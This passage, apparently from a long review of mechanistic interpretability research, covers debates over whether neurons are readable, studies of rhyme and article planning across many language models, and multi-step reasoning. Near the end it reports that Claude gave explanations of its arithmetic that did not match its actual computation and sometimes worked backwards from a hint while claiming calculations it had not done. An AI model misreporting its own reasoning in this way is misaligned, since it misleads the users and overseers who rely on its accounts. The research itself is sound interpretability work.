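Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers should try to extract that explanation. They reason that explaining a set of observations partly means compressing it, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. A network that generalises must have picked up some regularity in its training data, since a network trained on random data can only memorise. An explanation has to match the network's intermediate values at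 each layer as well as its outputs. The toy transcoder that replaced several steps with one-step shortcuts would fail this test even if its outputs were all correct.

People might still be unable to understand the explanation once they had it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. The conjecture implies that networks have few or no "alien concepts", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as concepts that matter to the machine's behaviour but that no explanation could get across to a person. Some unfamiliar concepts are not alien in this sense, because people can learn them with effort, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's.

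They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers, so nobody could test it as it stands. But the weak version matters because, if it is false, most of what drives a model lies beyond human understanding. In that case, they say, researchers who took up mechanistic interpretability for the sake of safety should consider doing something else. People would also lose the hope of continuing to learn from machines that know more than they do.

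Some of the work would still be useful. A developer can train a probe on examples of harmful requests, or steer a model away from blackmail, without understanding the concepts involved. An investigator could still explain an incident if its main cause happened to be intelligible. If only the strong version is false, the parts that remain unintelligible would matter mainly to someone who had to rule out a hidden plan.

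### Dissection, history and laws

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation of a network should look like. The most common approach is to take the network apart. Anthropic describes its approach as first finding the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact. The explanation is a list of parts and connections that someone can test by changing a part. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, a detector for cars uses detectors for wheels and windows.

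Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, thinks this shows how a model works but not why it works that way. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. For AI, she says, the equivalent of evolution is stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

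Her best example comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers kept these neurons from developing during training, though anyone looking at the finished network would assume that it needs them. The neurons may be left over from an early stage of learning. Switching one off at the end of training wouldn't reliably reveal this, because the rest of the network may by then interact with it so strongly that removing it does damage, even if the network would have performed better without ever developing it.

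For Saphra, a good explanation shows a structure and an ability arising together. She and her colleagues saw this in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Immediately after a certain internal structure developed, the models began to improve quickly at some difficult points of grammar. Timing alone could be a coincidence, so she also compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. If the structure and the behaviour occur together across runs, the link is probably real. But this method requires many runs and saved copies from the middle of training, and companies seldom share either for large models.

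A physicist might ignore the parts altogether and look for a simple law that connects a few measurable quantities. The best-known result of this kind is the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. When neither data nor computing power was in short supply, a language model's loss L, its error in predicting text, depended on its number of weights N roughly as

L = (c / N)^0.076

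where c is a constant. Doubling the size of the model cut the loss by about 5%, because 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95. Making the network deeper or wider at the same overall size hardly mattered.

The law held over a huge range of sizes, so it generalizes across models far better than any known circuit does. But it doesn't predict what a model will do in a particular case, and an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same loss. For a related reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes explanations by general law, because they don't trace the chain of causes. They also accept the risk that, in their own approach, a detailed account of the parts may never explain the whole.

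### Are neurons readable after all?

Dissecting a network requires agreement on its parts, which researchers lacked for several years. Most had given up on neurons as too muddled, which they blamed on superposition, and trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. But Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model's features came up with different maps. The usual summary scores are also poor at distinguishing features that reflect something the network learned from those that turn up in a network with random weights. One advantage of neurons is that they are the same for everyone who studies a model.

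Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. The larger dispute began in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire announced that he had been wrong about superposition. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that superposition occurs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can read most neurons directly if they have good tools and look hard enough.

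Cammarata went back to the field's most famous muddled neuron, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had seen the pictures hundreds of times. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he recalls spending a few seconds looking for one thing they might have in common and deciding it was a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects pointed shapes, but it is enough for Cammarata's argument that the grouping isn't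 arbitrary.

*Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, where later layers could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern gradually extends to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake it for a random mixture. As in Saphra's explanations, the neuron makes sense only to someone who knows how it developed.

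In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

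A change of definition might explain some of the change in GPT-2 XL. Chance can't explain it, because a random sample of 500 should be accurate to within about four percentage points. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also counts poles, and a pole is only half a neuron. Neurons in modern models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two sides separately, so a neuron with an unrelated function on each side would count as two clean poles. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they regard as one thing. This fits a maxim that Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." His Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it counts as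 clean depends on those choices.

A clever person can also find a common pattern in almost anything after the fact. Sometimes the pattern is real. One neuron that Cammarata examined fired on "pr" and on apparent gibberish from web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain "pr" words. But an explanation of a neuron is only a hypothesis until someone uses it to predict what the neuron will do.

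### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, and another model then had to work from the description alone. It could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but the alternative was random text, which is easy to tell from a passage about Colorado, for example. In a harder test, the model simulated a neuron's strong activations word by word, and putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the most impressive of the three results, because nobody can produce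 such text just by reworking examples they have already seen.

The descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters whether weak ones affect the model's output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP is divided into many groups of neurons, called experts, and only a few run on each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but under the 2020 scaling law, it is about the increase one would expect from making a model a third smaller. The law is based on much older models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that weak activations contribute meaningfully to the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

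Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's computation as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in both cases, so its effect is consistent even though the inputs that activate it look unrelated.

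Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results support Cammarata's practical conclusion more than his theory. The John neuron is readable because its two uses need the same word, even if neither use developed from the other.

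### Readable parts and a complete picture

Nanda was less impressed, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures. He also doubts that readable parts are enough for a complete understanding. Hindustan Times relays an example in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could, when they fire together, be part of a plan to take over the world.

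In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous group measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, because they have so many more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

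A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs. Most of these pairs presumably do nothing interesting together, but labels on individual neurons don't show which pairs do. If researchers couldn't explain 2–4% of those neurons, as with the poles in Qwen3-32B, each token would involve roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it progresses. He compares it to a crossword, in which each answer constrains the ones around it, and he thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. AI agents make trying to understand a whole network more realistic than it was when a person had to look at every neuron. But the published tests are of single neurons. Nobody has yet shown that understanding much of a large language model lets researchers predict what it will do in a situation they haven't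 tried.

### From one model to the next

The claim that most neurons are readable seems to hold for more than one kind of model. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. He reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts language models, the largest being Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights.

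Different models can still have mostly different neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs, and those neurons usually had a clear meaning. The models may have more in common than their matching neurons, because two networks could learn the same concepts but divide them among their neurons differently, as Cammarata's large and small networks do with cars.

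In a smaller experiment, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended the work on clock-face arithmetic to a wider class of mathematical operations. They could describe the whole family of circuits that the networks used, but which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. If language models behave the same way, researchers can hope to catalogue the possible mechanisms, but will have to check which ones a new model has. The planning studies fit this pattern, since planning appears in some models and not in others. Saphra adds that small accidents early in training can send a model in a direction from which it never recovers, and that this affects how it generalises.

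A model's design also affects how interpretable its neurons are. Cammarata and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, he can easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons. This is encouraging for anyone who wants readable models, but it also means that part of what the field attributed to neural networks in general came from one 2014 design. Some newer findings could also depend on a model's design. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, had already grouped similar tokens. The group hasn't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

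Even neurons and straight directions may not always be the right units of analysis. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model that had learned a simulated car's position. When researchers moved the model's activations in a straight line from those for one position to those for another, the output sometimes became nonsensical along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place.

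Further training seems to change a model's structure less than training a new model from scratch does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for some purpose, with those of the original models. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This agrees with the better results of Venhoff and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning mostly taught a model when to use skills it already had. A map of a pretrained model's neurons could therefore remain useful for every release a company builds on that model.

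A change of architecture is a harder test, and one has already begun. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* discussed the arrival of recurrent language models. An ordinary reasoning model writes its intermediate results as text and reads them back, but a recurrent one can feed the activations from its last layer back into its first without writing anything out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the neuron results to carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs, perhaps until fully recurrent ones become the norm, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check. A recurrent model might still have readable neurons, but researchers would have to follow them through many passes without the written reasoning they now use to decide where to look.

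## What has been found about planning

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a language model had chosen a rhyming word for the end of a line before it began to write the line. Other researchers have since looked for the same mechanism in more than twenty models, so the finding is a good test of how far a discovery about one model applies to others. The finding also matters for safety, because if a model can choose a goal without writing it down, people who read only its output won't see the goal.

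### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing words that made sense and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

An attribution graph traced backwards from "rabbit" showed that important parts of the circuit were at the line break, which the model processes as a token. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed into other features at the end of that line, which made the model output the word.

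The team tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead. The team also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. They tried this at different tokens, one at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. When the researchers traced why the model had written "like", they found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and used different wording to lead up to "habit".

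Finally, the team added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it makes sense and leads naturally to its last word. One of the successes the team shows ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

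The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word that somebody else has placed at the line break, but not how often the model places one there itself. The paper gives only a rough figure for that. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Nobody outside Anthropic can find out which, because the company has not released the model's weights or the transcoder.

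### Forward and backward planning

The couplet experiment combines two findings that later researchers have tried to separate. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call them forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation in the model's activations causes it to produce a particular word or idea later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. The "rabbit" features did both, since they led the model to write "rabbit" and, before that, the word "like" to prepare for it.

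A probe that can predict a future word from a model's activations does not prove that the model planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. Even a representation that causes a later word may not be part of a plan in the full sense, which also requires backward planning, where the representation influences the words leading up to the later one. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and may need that representation to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" in between whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

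Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the future. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives an example, based on earlier research on rats. In 2007, neuroscientists found that when a rat reached a difficult junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus briefly represented places ahead of it, first along one route and then along another. Sion looked for something similar in a language model by training probes to identify the option that the model had not chosen in a simple world described in text. A probe could do this by detecting the chosen option and inferring the other by elimination. When Sion removed this shortcut, the probe was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the alternative, because a different probe might have found it.

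### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, wanted a test simple enough to run on many models. They chose 23, from four families and with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), and steered them without a transcoder. They had 1,050 first lines, spread evenly over ten rhymes. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they used the vector

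v = 1.5 × (ā₂ − ā₁)

where ā₁ is the model's average activation at the end of first lines with the original rhyme, and ā₂ is the average for lines with the new one. They added v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Nearly all of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and the exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst. To look for backward planning, the team took the second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply a new final word. Without the first line, the model could infer the rhyme only from the remaining words of the second. All the models did better than chance, and the words in steered lines indicated the new rhyme about as strongly as the words in ordinary lines indicated the original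 one.

For example, after a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

The team concluded that planning of this kind is universal, even in models with a billion parameters. The steering result alone is weak evidence for that. If researchers change the activations at "pain" until they resemble those at "sick", a model that improvises will also produce the new rhyme, because it will use the altered activations when it reaches the end of the second line. The test with the missing first line is better evidence, since improvising does not require preparing for the rhyme. A shared topic might explain part of the result, though. Lines that end in "night"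 and "light" tend to be about similar things, so a vector averaged over 85 such lines may encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen started with a much shorter plan. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". To choose correctly, a model has to predict, at least roughly, that "accountant" is coming. They used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models to compare sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

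Every model was good at choosing "a", the more common article, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time, even where "an" was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active in that model before it chose the article, and they activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made the model worse at choosing "an", while boosting such features to five times their usual strength often corrected models that had failed. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a".

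The "accountant" features might have favoured "an" directly because the two words often occur together. To check, the researchers boosted these features again while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must have passed through later features. They also found planning in sentences where the words do not form a stock phrase. Given a prompt saying that there were five dogs and four went away, a model has to compute that one remains before it writes "is" instead of "are". Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

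The result for small models may depend on which sentences are tested. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studied the same choice in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia. Just before the article, the models' activations contained a forecast of the word after it. The correct word was among the forecast's top five about 90% of the time. Kim and Lee then changed the part of the forecast that represents whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound, and the models switched to the other article in 84–90% of cases.

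This contradicts Hanna and Ameisen less directly than it seems to. Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model had predicted both the article and the following word correctly, so their results describe how small models get "an" right, not how often. They also say that their method doesn't identify the exact computation, and the change they made might have directly affected which article the model chose. But their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that planning even one word ahead needs 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found the beginnings of the mechanism in Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

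### Little planning in verse

To study longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. Unlike Claude, it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse made it attend to the end of the first line and pick up the sound to match. In one couplet, it retrieved the sound of "stayed" about halfway through the second line and finished with "laid".

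The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and smaller models did worse. This is forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

Researchers tested for backward planning by comparing two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had built the steered line around that rhyme, it should have done better on the steered line, but it did equally well on both. Without steering, it finished the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that suited the new rhyme.

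The larger models showed a few exceptions. A feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night", and it seemed to prepare that short phrase but not the whole line. When the researchers added similar features to ordinary stories, models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase around the word, and larger models did so more often. The researchers conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for tasks common enough in training to make planning worthwhile, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism.

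### Stored at the line break, used elsewhere

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores information about its rhyme and whether it uses the information stored there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the final word of the second line, which was on average eight tokens away. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency, but on couplets the probes did far better. In the largest model of each family, the activations at the line break also held clearly more information about the rhyme than those at the first token of the new line. Judging by the probes alone, all three of these models seem to plan at the line break.

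Ma and Rui then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time, and counted how often the model's line rhymed with "fear". Copying the activations at that last word changed the rhyme in most models. In one case the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

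At the line break, the same swap worked in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word. Around layer 30, it came to depend on the line break instead, and at layer 33 the swap produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples. In the other 13 models, swapping the line break's activations at every layer at once produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break, sometimes a great deal, but they kept using the rhyming word itself.

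The researchers traced the change in Gemma-3-27B to a few attention heads. Swapping any one head had no measurable effect. But swapping only what five heads had carried from the last word to the line break made the model produce the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Swapping random sets of heads had no effect.

The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. The contrast between models is much better supported. Ma and Rui repeated the test on the largest model of each family, using steering vectors and many more prompts, and again only Gemma-3-27B responded at the line break. Maar and colleagues had already found a strong effect there in only two of their models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

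A model that ignores the line break can still plan, since from the start of the second line it could use the word it has to rhyme with to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured whether the rhyme changed, but not whether the words before it changed to fit. Their result rules out the line break as the location of a plan in these models, but the models may still plan elsewhere.

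### Smaller models and a later Claude

In 2025 Nainani, Watts and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for features that pointed to a later word and whose suppression would change both that word and the words leading to it, but found none. Features for "habit" mattered only when the model wrote that word.

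The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. So even one small model may plan in some cases and not in others.

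Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the original steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong but unexpected effect. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the added word "around" became the first word of the line 703 times, while the rhyme at the end was unaffected. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the "about" of the original poem.

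This failure might only mean that Jacopin had picked the wrong features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a finished rhyme. Jacopin had to search for features that promote rhyming words, which may be involved in writing a word but not in planning it. Jacopin therefore ran a further test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features, replacing the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem identical except for the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states were measurably different, so the state at the line break did contain information about the earlier word, but the model made no detectable use of it for the rhyme. Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger.

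Jacopin's checks also show how easily a study of this kind can go wrong. The best steering strength varied 25-fold between set-ups, and the original paper doesn't report the strengths it used. Choosing a different feature for the same rhyme raised one effect from 3.5 times the baseline to more than 33,000 times. An earlier analysis by Jacopin found rhyme features active where they were inactive, because the code read the activations from the wrong place in the network. By the measure chosen in advance, steering seemed to increase the number of lines with the new rhyme from 21 to 38, but Jacopin noticed that many of these lines merely repeated the added word. After excluding lines in which that word appeared before the end, Jacopin found that steering reduced the number from 20 to 4.

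Anthropic repeated the couplet experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they steered the model with the difference between the two activations, it wrote, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

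The steering worked about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is still the best evidence that the original finding was not a quirk of one model or one kind of transcoder. Its weakness is that Opus 4.6, without steering, finished the couplet with exactly the line that Claude 3.5 Haiku had written, which by then had been public for more than a year. If Opus 4.6 had learned the couplet from its training text, it would naturally represent "rabbit" at the line break. The researchers could easily fix this by using new couplets, which would show whether the model plans rhymes that were not in its training text.

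### Why the results differ

Maar and colleagues found planning in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little in verse, even at 14 billion parameters. The results differ partly because the tests did. Maar and colleagues tested whether the words in a line make it possible to guess its rhyme better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the old line does. A model that adjusted its words slightly to suit the rhyme could pass the first test and fail the second, and many of these models may do roughly that.

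The methods also differ. Maar and colleagues averaged over many lines, which captures everything that distinguishes one rhyme from another. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features using a rule that they acknowledge misses a fair number. This could explain why steering worked poorly in small models for Hanna and Ameisen but not for Maar and colleagues.

Neither explanation accounts for Gemma-3-27B, which behaved differently from Ma and Rui's other models even though they used the same definition and method on all of them. Size doesn't explain it either, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and doesn't use the line break, while Gemma2 9B, a third of Gemma-3-27B's size, does. Ma and Rui don't know what in the model's design or training is responsible. Someone who had studied only Gemma-3-27B would have wrongly concluded that models in general move the rhyme to the line break,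 and someone who had studied only Llama-3.1-70B would have wrongly concluded that the line break is irrelevant in general.

Some findings from one model carry over to others. In Gemma2 9B, Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3 models, attention carries the sound of the rhyme forward from the end of the first line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for 59–93% of the steering effect in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues examined. Where the sound is stored and when the model starts to use it vary much more between models. The original claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this couplet still stands, as does its discoverers' modest description of it as an existence proof. The broader claim that language models plan their rhymes holds only if "plan" means little more than keeping the rhyme available and favouring it.

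Newer models may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training a model always receives the correct earlier words, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes, such as an "a" where "accountant" needs "an". In reinforcement learning it continues from its own words, and a bad start lowers its reward. They suggest that this encourages more planning. Maar and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions scored higher on planning than the versions without it. This fits the suggestion but doesn't establish it, since such training often involves more than reinforcement learning.

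## What has been found about reasoning and world models

Language models can solve problems that take several steps of reasoning, but how they do it is less clear, especially when they answer without writing any steps down. A model might combine two facts to reach an answer, or the whole question might have appeared in its training text. Researchers also want to know whether a model trained only on sequences of words or game moves acquires a world model and uses it to produce its output. A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever the sequences describe.

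### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features.

The team tested the longer path on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that make the model name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas could not have produced that answer,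 so the model must have used the state as an intermediate step.

The experiment doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes, or how often models rely on shortcuts alone. A correct answer to a familiar question is therefore weak evidence that a model took both steps.

In a more practical case, the researchers described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disease.

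Some graphs were less clear. For a man with signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell two possible diagnoses apart. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the diagnoses or had just associated chest pain with heart trouble.

### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so combining the last digit with an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify the sum as 95.

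The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such explanations to follow. The method the model described is a correct way to add, so a user who checked the explanation would find no error.

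Anthropic describes a more worrying mismatch in its summary for general readers. When asked to compute the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. This is weak evidence on its own because their tools miss a lot. But when the prompt included a hint about the answer, they found that Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as the written steps implied. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from the text whether written reasoning matches the computation behind it.

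The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts where the sum was not written out. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to add about 39 minutes to a period that began at minute 6. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. The use of the same feature in otherwise unrelated texts is better evidence of a general method than any number of correct sums.

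Studies of other models describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that climbs as it turns. They propose that the models add by rotating these representations, much as Nanda's small network did with clock-face arithmetic. This may be partly compatible with the earlier account, since height on a helix can encode a number's rough size and angle can encode its last digit. Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B used circular representations of numbers to work out dates. To find the month six months after August, the model converted August to 8, added 6 to make 14, and converted the result to February.

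### Whether bananas are yellow

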